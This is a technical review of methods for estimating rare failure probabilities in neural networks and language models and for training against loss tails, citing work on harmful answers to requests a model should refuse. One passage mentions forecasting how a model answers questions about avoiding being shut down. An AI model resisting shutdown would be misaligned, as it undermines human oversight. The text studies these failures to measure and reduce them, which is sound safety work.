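A language model samples its answers, so it can also fail rarely on a single fixed query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied 313 requests that a model ought to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the model sampled 10,000 answers to each. A second model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce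 a "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, gave at least one answer judged harmful for only 17.9% of the requests, so the judge's false alarms must have been rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by the ratio of the probabilities the two versions assigned to it. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

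They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the probability measured for one wording is a poor predictor of the probability for another. In one case, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised it from an estimated 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no advance knowledge of where the failures are, but it does need a measure of how close each input comes to failing, such as the safety margin g. It uses a series of falling thresholds b₁ > b₂ > … > 0 and writes the failure probability as a product:

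$$P_f = P(g\le b_1)\;P(g\le b_2\mid g\le b_1)\;\cdots\;P(g\le 0\mid g\le b_{m-1}).$$

If one input in ten falls below the first threshold, one in ten of those falls below the second, and so on, six steps lead to a failure probability of one in a million. Each factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate. In a typical version, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution and calculate their margins.
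2. Keep the 100 inputs with the smallest margins, and use the largest of these 100 margins as the next threshold.
3. Change the kept inputs at random in small steps until there are 1,000 again, undoing any step that takes the margin back above the threshold. A further acceptance rule, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, keeps common inputs common and rare ones rare.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs fail, then multiply the shares.

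Estimating a probability of one in a million this way takes about 5,500 runs. If the inputs in each round were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of 23%, and ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs to be as accurate. The real error is larger because inputs that descend from the same parent resemble each other.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces splitting to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They tested it on 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of these properties but not the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ordinary sampling missed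 the 8 with the rarest violations, even with 10 billion draws for each property.

Splitting was also faster, typically taking 3 seconds against 3 minutes, but it still needed a lot of computation. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs per round and tried 1,000 small changes to each, so each round required 10 million runs of the network. That is practical for a network with six input values, but not for a large language model.

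When a property has no violations, the thresholds never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero. This statistical conclusion doesn't prove that there are no violations, since some may exist in a region the search never entered. Webb and colleagues also warn against relying on the method where an attacker chooses the inputs.

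Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to commercial language models using far fewer runs. They looked for prompts that make a model write excessively long responses, which waste computing power. Small random steps are hard to take in text, so they generated each 40-token prompt from 200 random numbers, using a fixed rule to turn the numbers into tokens of a small open model. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens.

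For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the rounds went as follows:

| Round | Length threshold (tokens) | Share of responses reaching it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.000335 |

The whole calculation took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced only one such response on average, too few for a useful estimate.

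The number 0.000335 applies only to this artificial distribution of prompts, which hardly anyone would type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When Eshra and colleagues took the tokens from a different model, the estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, Nemotron-Nano-9B's probability of an excessively long response was 54.5% with its own tokens and 0.93% with those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not failure rates in actual use, and recommend them for comparing models under the same prompts. Even that comparison is unreliable if the ranking of the models depends on which model supplies the tokens.

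They checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling, and the averages over repeated runs agreed. They don't claim the estimates are accurate for much smaller probabilities, where such a check would take too much computation.

Splitting works best when inputs get gradually worse on the way to failure. If a model fails only when a prompt contains one exact phrase, prompts without the phrase have normal margins, which don't show where the failure is. The search will then move towards other, less important weaknesses.

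### Estimates from inside the model

Importance sampling and splitting both have to find inputs that cause the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that finding such inputs can be impossible even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of 2²⁵⁶ codes. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but if we treat the codes as random, each has a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

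Researchers looked for a similar shortcut in real networks. Suppose an output occurs exactly when two internal quantities are both unusually high, and each is high in 1 run out of 1,000. If the two are independent, a tester who does 65,536 runs would see each of them high about 66 times, but would have only a 6% chance of seeing both high at once. Even without seeing the output, the tester can multiply the two frequencies and estimate its probability at one in a million.

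Wu and Hilton's main method generalises this. It splits the network's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the output. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a weakness because uncorrelated quantities can still tend to take extreme values together.

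The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind to find how often it ranked each possible next token first. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would probably not find even one example.

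Two kinds of importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. A normal curve fitted to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The ranking is less firm than it looks, because importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for a zero estimate, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone testing a new model would not know.

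Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the error measure with one that stays finite at zero. They also ran multilevel splitting on the network's internal states, which change continuously and so avoid the difficulty of taking small steps in text. Their results show how much the ranking depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton's measure is

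$$r - \ln r - 1,$$

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs only 1.4.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method was the most accurate for two of the three models and tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination, whose errors are mostly overestimates, beat splitting. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor concerned about catastrophes may prefer the method that errs on the high side. That is reasonable as long as the method also errs high on other models, which tests on three small models can't establish. Splitting had a similar weakness. It drew internal states from a fitted distribution instead of the real one, and that mismatch caused some of its worst underestimates.

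All these experiments concern a single output token and inputs made of independent random tokens. Wu and Hilton note that the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or sequences of actions.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures without searching for them. Their method starts from the fact that a query that has never produced an unwanted output may still have a small probability p of producing one. If the unwanted output is one specific text, a tester can calculate p from the model's token probabilities in a single run. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate p by sampling many answers.

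Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which spreads out the small values. They then sort the test queries by score and look at the share S(ψ) of queries that score above each value. To the ten highest scores they fit a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b .$$

The score that one query in n exceeds is where S = 1/n, so the forecast for n queries is

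$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}} .$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line passes through a score of −2 at one query in 100, and −1.5 at one in 1,000. The score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries, and the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its probability of an unwanted output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
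| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel type, the chance of exceeding a high value falls roughly exponentially, so its logarithm is nearly a straight line. Normal and exponential distributions lead to this type. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores lead to the Gumbel type, or that a test of 1,000 queries reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

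The main tests used requests for dangerous information that a model should refuse, and compared forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries with results from 10,000 to 90,000. For the riskiest query, a line fitted to the ten highest scores gave a probability that was off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal fit to all the scores was off by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The line gave an underestimate in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%, which matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

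Forecasts that are off by an average factor of 50 can still be useful when the probabilities are tiny, as most of these were, and 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 72% and the average cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of 3,000 or more. A user can't tell beforehand which group a forecast belongs to.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how a model would answer multiple-choice questions, such as ones about avoiding being shut down, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the test made the unwanted answer more likely than not. In those cases, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal fit, a much smaller advantage for the line.

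A system can be unsafe even if its riskiest query has a low probability of producing an unwanted output. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing one, the chance of at least one unwanted output is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it could be high even when no single query was especially risky.

### What breaks the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the sources of this method's error mathematically. One source is chance. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-a-thousand score, but in about one test set in ten it is a one-in-10,000 score or rarer. This tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' line overestimated more often than it underestimated. Using larger test sets and fitting the line to more than ten scores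 make it steadier, although the extra scores bring in queries from further outside the tail.

Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too high if the highest scores rise more slowly than the line as the number of queries grows, and too low if they rise faster. If a test set has not reached the tail, its ten highest scores can follow a straight line even though the scores from more queries would curve away from it.

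The most dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a risky kind of input. Suppose one query in 20,000 is especially risky. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none, while 100,000 queries in use will contain about five. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low even though the test queries were a random sample. If the test queries come from a different source than the real ones, as when testers write mild prompts and users write hostile ones, the forecast can be wrong by any amount.

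Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates on real prompts. They selected prompts marked as toxic from users' conversations with chatbots and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, extrapolating only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

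Angell and colleagues got better agreement when they forecast the highest risk among unseen requests, using their importance-sampling estimates as the probabilities. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled some in the first. This almost entirely removes the problem of kinds of input missing from the first group.

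A tester can run a similar check before release by fitting the line to a tenth of the test set and forecasting the highest scores in the rest. A poor forecast is a good reason not to extrapolate further, but an accurate one is weaker evidence that extrapolating will work, because the check can't cover kinds of input that are missing from the whole test set.

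## Training a model on the distribution of its losses

To make a model's failures rarer, a developer can randomly alter the training examples and adjust the weights according to the resulting losses. For a classifier, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A loss of 0.1 means that p is about 90%, and a loss of 4 means that it is about 1.8%.

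Many random disturbances of one photograph produce a distribution of losses. Training has to reduce that distribution to a single number, and the method of reduction determines which disturbances the model learns from.

### The average, the tail and the worst case

Suppose a classifier with ten classes sees 100 random disturbances of a photograph. The loss is 0.1 for 95 of them and 4 for the other 5, which the model therefore gets wrong. Noise training minimises the average loss:

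$$\frac{95 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 4}{100} = 0.295 .$$

A second objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a set percentage of cases with the highest losses. If the worst 5% of cases have an average loss of 4, the CVaR for that 5% is 4. Adversarial training minimises the loss for the worst disturbance to the input within a set limit, even if random noise would almost never produce that disturbance. If a search finds a disturbance that gives a loss of 9, training tries to reduce that loss.

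Now compare this model with a second one that is less confident on the easy disturbances and much better on the hard ones:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for 95 disturbances | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss for the other 5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Average loss | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Failure probability | 5% | 0 |

Model 2 never fails, because it always gives the correct class a probability of at least 55%, yet noise training would favor model 1. CVaR ranks model 2 as better here, but it doesn't measure the probability of failure either. Cutting the five large losses from 4 to 3 would lower the CVaR by a quarter and leave all five answers wrong.

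### Gradients and costs

Training changes the model's weights in steps, using the gradient, which measures how the objective changes with each weight. In noise training, every disturbance counts equally, at 1/100 each in the example. The gradient of −ln p with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, which is about −0.095 for each of the 95 harmless disturbances (loss 0.1) and −0.98 for each of the five failures (loss 4). The harmless disturbances therefore account for about 65% of the total gradient for that score, and the failures for 35%.

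For CVaR there is a convenient formula. If L is the loss and ρ is the share of worst cases,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = \min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,E\big[\max(0,\,L-\alpha)\big]\right\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold α affect the gradient, and each counts 1/ρ times as much as it would in the average. In the example, each of the five failures has a weight of 1/5, and the other 95 disturbances have no weight. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turns this formula into a training method. For each image, the method draws several random disturbances, moves α towards its best value in small steps, and then updates the network using only the losses above α.

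A small sample can miss the tail. With 20 disturbances per image, there is a 36% chance that none comes from the bad 5%, and the update then uses only harmless disturbances. For a tail of 1%, the chance is 82%.

Adversarial training uses one disturbance per image, but has to search for it. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixel values a little in the direction that increases the loss, while keeping each pixel's total change within the limit. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so ten steps make training take roughly eleven times as long.

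*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed one pass through the training data on a small network. Ordinary training and noise training each took 3 seconds, adversarial training with ten steps took 30, and CVaR training with 20 disturbances per image took 61. Robey and colleagues had claimed that their CVaR method needed considerably less computation than adversarial training. At about 3 seconds per disturbance, it would be faster than ten-step adversarial training only with fewer than ten disturbances per image.

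### From a tolerated failure rate to CVaR

CVaR was not what Robey and colleagues originally set out to minimise. They wanted few images to have a failure probability above a tolerance ρ, which means minimising

$$P_{(x,y)}\Big[\,P_\delta\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big) > \rho\,\Big],$$

where x is an image, y its correct label and δ a random disturbance. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves this share exactly as it was, so it provides no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with a quantile, the smallest loss that at most a share ρ of disturbances exceed. That is also hard to minimise, so they used CVaR, which is never lower than the quantile and is its tightest convex upper bound.

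The bound can still be very loose. For model 1 with a tolerance of 5%, the quantile is 0.1 and the CVaR is 4. The photograph already meets the original requirement, but CVaR training keeps adjusting the model to lower the loss on the disturbances that the tolerance was meant to allow. This gives the model extra protection but may make it less accurate elsewhere.

A simple case shows why tolerating a few failures might help accuracy so much. Robey and colleagues considered a linear classifier for two classes, each normally distributed around its own mean, with disturbances spread evenly through a ball of radius ε. The best classifier against the worst case must classify as if each mean were ε closer to the origin. With a tolerance of ρ, the shift is only v, the distance from the centre of the ball to a slice at its edge containing a share ρ of its volume.

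In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre, so v is small. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a tolerance of 1%, v is about 4% of ε. As the number of dimensions grows, the loss of accuracy approaches zero for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not for a tolerance of exactly zero. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeats this result. The result also implies that random noise barely affects such a classifier even without special training, so special training can improve it only slightly.

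Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Images right under at least 99% of disturbances | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
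| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

These results favour training on the tail of the loss distribution. The CVaR model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one and much steadier under noise, but it was not robust to adversarial attacks. Surprisingly, training with noise brought no improvement.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

Zhang and colleagues later compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven image datasets and ten network designs. They found that adversarial training generally gave higher probabilistic robustness (the probability that a correct prediction stays correct under random disturbances) than methods designed to improve it. They cautiously suggest that the specialised methods may have little practical use.

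Their main example is ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. Every method that used disturbances trained with the same limit of 8/255. The tests used uniform noise with limits from 0.03 to 0.12:

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness at 0.03 | Robustness at 0.12 | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% | 3 |
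| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 44.8% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 160 |

KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training that looks for the disturbance that most changes the model's output probabilities, instead of the one that most increases the loss. AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several PGD searches for each image and trains on the failure surrounded by the widest region of other failures.

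The table seems to undermine the case for training on a distribution of disturbances. Someone worried only about random noise would apparently do better to train the model against a simulated attacker, especially if the noise might be strong.

### Counting the images that were wrong from the start

The robustness columns include only images that the model classified correctly before any noise. The PGD model gets 16% of undisturbed images wrong, and its score ignores all of them. Multiplying robustness by accuracy gives the share of all images that start correct and stay correct. For the PGD model at 0.03, that is 0.838 × 0.996, or about 83.5%. The same calculation for the other methods and noise limits gives a different picture:

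| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |

At a noise strength of 0.03, the level used in training, uniform-noise training beats PGD training by almost ten points. PGD training overtakes it somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10 and leads by 13 points at 0.12, so which method is better depends on how strong the noise will be in use. At 0.03, ordinary training is only 0.7 points behind uniform-noise training, so the choice between those two hardly matters at that strength.

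Zhang and colleagues defend leaving out images that the model misclassifies before noise is added. They say that Robey and colleagues' code included these images by mistake, and that a model that stays wrong under noise isn't usefully robust. The second point is correct, but Robey and colleagues' measure compares each prediction on a noisy image with the true label, so it already counts staying wrong as a failure. Their PGD model accordingly scores 82.3%, below its accuracy of 84.4%. Zhang and colleagues report 98.0% on the same measure for initially correct images only. Multiplying this by their model's accuracy, which counts the initial errors as failures, gives 82.2%, almost the same as Robey and colleagues' result.

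One part of the benchmark apparently counts every image too. Zhang and colleagues report that the PGD model's robustness at 0.03 is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. The test score in this comparison can't be the published 99.6%, because the training score would then be 111%, but 83.5% would make sense. If that is the comparison, adversarial training overfits considerably more than noise training, whose gap is 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues explain this by showing that their upper bound on the gap contains an extra term for adversarial training, because the worst disturbance can change abruptly as the weights change.

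The restricted score is useful for studying the effect of noise separately from other errors. The share of all images is the relevant number for a user who needs to know how often the model will be wrong.

The two studies still give conflicting results on whether CVaR improves on plain noise training. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, CVaR classified 88.6% of all images correctly under at least 99% of disturbances, compared with 79.2% for noise training. The figures from PRBench work out to 83.2% for CVaR and 89.4% for noise training. A different tolerance ρ may be part of the reason. Robey and colleagues found that a smaller ρ improves accuracy under attack and reduces ordinary accuracy, and PRBench's CVaR model is more accurate under attack than theirs and has lower ordinary accuracy. It withstood 33% of PGD attacks, compared with under 1% for theirs, though stronger attacks reduced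 that 33% to zero. Noise training takes a twentieth of the time CVaR does, so it is the sensible method to try first.

### Why preparing for an attacker helps against noise

As with the PROVEN bounds, random changes to pixels partly cancel, while the changes in an attack add up. Suppose a model's margin is a linear function of 3,072 pixel values that all matter equally, each with slope a. An attack that moves every pixel by 8/255 reduces the margin by about 96a. Uniform noise of up to 0.12 changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 3.8a. If the attack doesn't change the model's prediction, the noise could do so only by reducing the margin by more than about 25 standard deviations. Real networks aren't linear, but this explains how training within a limit of 0.03 can protect against random noise four times as strong.

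The comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is the best preparation for strong noise, because none of the models trained on noise of up to 0.12, as a developer who expected such noise would surely do. The Gaussian row suggests that training on stronger noise might help. All the models that Zhang and colleagues tested with both kinds of noise on this dataset and network did worse with Gaussian noise than with uniform noise of the same nominal size, so the Gaussian noise was probably stronger. The model that trained on Gaussian noise equalled PGD at 0.12 and beat it at every lower level.

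When the test also uses Gaussian noise, the noise-trained model gets 86.1% of all images right at a noise strength of 0.08, against 81.0% for the PGD-trained model. At 0.12, the PGD-trained model leads, 76.7% to 65.8%. The benchmark therefore shows that adversarial training gives higher accuracy when the noise is much stronger than the developer expected, but it doesn't test the case where the developer knows the strength and trains for it.

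The gap also depends on the network. ViT-B is larger, has a different design, and was pretrained on other images. With uniform-noise training, it classifies 97.6% of all images correctly at 0.03 and 86.2% at 0.12. PGD gives lower accuracy at both levels (87.1% and 84.6%). KL-PGD gives clearly lower accuracy at 0.03 (89.4%) but slightly higher accuracy at 0.12 (87.0%).

For mild noise of known strength, noise training seems the better choice because it adds almost no computation and preserves accuracy. Adversarial training is worth its lower accuracy if attacks are possible or the noise may be far stronger than in training. In that case, KL-PGD looks preferable to standard PGD because, in these examples, it is more accurate at every noise level and takes about the same time.

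### Probabilistic adversarial training

A method from September 2026 tries to combine the two approaches. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Let m be the smallest loss that a misclassified disturbance can have. Every failure then contributes at least m to the loss, so the average loss is at least m times the failure probability, and

$$\text{probabilistic robustness} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{E[L]}{m} .$$

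The paper expresses this bound in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, one for disturbances close to the original image and one for inputs with a high loss. Increasing the bound means increasing that distance. Terms in the proof cancel to leave the average loss under noise, divided by m.

When a model misclassifies an input, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so m is at least ln 2, or 0.69. With m = 0.69, the bound for model 1 is 57%, and its true robustness is 95%. The bound for model 2 is 55%, although that model never fails. The bound is valid for both models but is higher for the less robust one, because it depends on the average loss.

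To estimate the average, the method samples disturbances with their probability under the original noise scaled in proportion to e^(cL), where L is the loss and c = 0.42. This raises the ratio of disturbances with a loss of 4 to those with a loss of 0.1 about fivefold. Weighting each loss by e^(−cL) would undo this exactly. The paper proves that training with these full weights on enough samples leads back to the average loss under the original noise, which is the objective of plain noise training.

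The experiments use a different version, which draws only one disturbance per image, so the weights compare different images in a batch. With c unchanged, the hardest images would have almost no influence, so the paper replaces c in the weights with 0.001. The weights for losses of 0.1 and 4 then differ by only 0.4%. The paper describes the weighting as a way to reduce the influence of extreme examples, but at this setting it barely does so, and the method is close to unweighted adversarial training with a different way of finding disturbances.

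This may be an improvement on the original plan. If the sampling were exact, the practical version would minimise a quantity called the entropic risk,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E\big[e^{\lambda L}\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.419,$$

while also giving slightly less weight to vulnerable images. This risk lies between the average loss and the worst case. It is 0.55 for model 1 and 0.32 for model 2, so unlike the average it prefers the model that never fails. The sampling is far from exact, however. The algorithm takes gradient steps of size 0.3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, whereas the standard formula for such sampling would require about 0.77. With so little noise, it mostly searches for one harmful disturbance, much as PGD does, but with a penalty on large disturbances instead of a fixed limit.

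The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and two networks, ResNet-18 and the wider WRN-50-2. The gains were largest for the strongest noise, at a scale of 0.2. The last two columns multiply robustness by accuracy, as before:

| Dataset and network | Robustness, PGD | Robustness, new method | All images, PGD | All images, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0% | 80.6% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
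| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 25.6% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 59.0% | 67.1% | 29.2% | 33.5% |

The advantage therefore doesn't come from ignoring images that were wrong from the start. At this noise level, the new method also beats the best of the other methods in the paper by 1 to 3 percentage points, measured over all images. At a scale of 0.1, it does worse in all four settings than clean logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for the original and the attacked image. The new method is also weaker against real attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its accuracy under a PGD attack is 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training.

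*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* credits much of the gain to the weighting. On CIFAR-100 with the wider network, removing the weights lowered robustness at 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0%, but with ResNet-18 it made no difference. A change of less than 1% in the weights is unlikely to have caused a three-point gain. The paper gives a single result for each setting and doesn't report how much results vary with the training seed. One comparison suggests that they can vary widely. Adding the same slight weights to a simpler, one-step form of adversarial training raised robustness from 21% to 74% on CIFAR-10 with the wider network, but lowered it in the other three settings. The unweighted run that reached only 21% seems to have gone wrong.

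The new method takes 100 search steps per image. One pass through the data takes about seven minutes on a single graphics processor, so the full 100 passes take almost 12 hours. It is still unclear whether that is worthwhile for random noise, because the paper does not compare the method with noise training or CVaR. The obvious comparison would be a network trained on noise at a scale of 0.2, which would need about as much computation as ordinary training.

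## Guarantees when the assumed distribution is wrong

Every failure probability holds only for a stated input distribution, and the inputs in use may not follow it. Noise can be stronger than the noise a network trained on. Conditions can change, as when a camera tested in summer has to work through the winter. An attacker searches for inputs that cause failure instead of drawing them at random.

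### Rare under noise, easy to find

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured the difference on a ResNet-18 network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, counting only the images it classified correctly before any disturbance. Under uniform noise of up to 16/255 per pixel, 97.2% of its predictions stayed correct. For every image, AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, found a disturbance within the same limit that changed the prediction.

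Even an attacker who only guesses benefits from repeated attempts. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, 3 million random tries have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and a program that makes 35 tries a second can complete them in about a day. Wang and colleagues include such unsophisticated attackers among the cases that probabilistic robustness covers, which is reasonable only if something limits the number of tries, such as an account that locks after ten.

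Many systems, however, have no attacker and face only random disturbances, such as rain and sensor noise. Protecting them against every possible disturbance can reduce their performance. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025) explains that, in engineering design in general, the worst combination of conditions determines a worst-case design, so other designs can perform better in most conditions. In the image experiments on training, preparing for an attacker lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points.

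Worst-case robustness is also hard to establish. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) points out that even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, far too many to check. Testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on the share of robust predictions, because a prediction that withstands the attacks tried may still fail under another. Mathematical certificates give a lower limit, and the gap between the two limits is often large.

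Mu and Lim also criticise probabilistic robustness, because the tolerated share of harmful disturbances has to be justified, and so does the confidence level that comes with testing on a finite sample. The tolerated share can often be derived from the cost of failure, as it was for the invoice company, whose costs implied a threshold of 4%.

Three settings show where each requirement fits:

| Setting | Source of the disturbances | Suitable requirement |
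|---|---|---|
| A camera on a factory line | Noise that engineers have measured | A low failure probability under that noise |
| The same camera outdoors | Weather, which may differ from the test period | A low failure probability under a range of distributions |
| A filter for malicious network traffic | People looking for a way past it | Worst-case robustness |

### Protecting against a range of distributions

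The engineers responsible for the outdoor camera can name a plausible input distribution P but have good reason not to trust it. Crespo and colleagues warn that a design based on a badly chosen distribution can grossly underperform in practice. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single distribution with a neighbourhood U of distributions around P, and minimises the highest expected loss over all of them:

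$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q\in U}\; E_{X\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,X)\big].$$

θ is whatever the designer can choose, such as a network's weights. The formula describes a game in which the designer picks θ and an opponent then picks the worst distribution Q in the neighbourhood.

One simple neighbourhood contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than k times as likely as it is under P. Suppose a camera misreads 1% of road signs on dry days and 11% on rainy days, and 10% of the test days were rainy. Its average error rate is 2%. With k = 2, the opponent can raise the share of rainy days to 20%, which raises the error rate to 3%.

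For this neighbourhood, the highest expected loss is exactly the conditional value at risk (CVaR). To make the average loss as high as possible, the opponent multiplies the weight of the worst outcomes by k and works down the list until the weights add up to 1. That happens after a share 1/k of the original distribution, and all other outcomes get a weight of zero. The result is the average loss over the worst 1/k of cases:

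$$\max_{Q:\; dQ/dP\,\le\, k} E_Q[L] = \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/k}(L).$$

For the camera, the worst half of the days is the rainy tenth plus four tenths that were dry. Their average error rate is (0.1 × 11% + 0.4 × 1%) / 0.5 = 3%, as before. Similarly, training on the worst 5% of disturbances prepares a model for any change that makes a disturbance up to 20 times as common.

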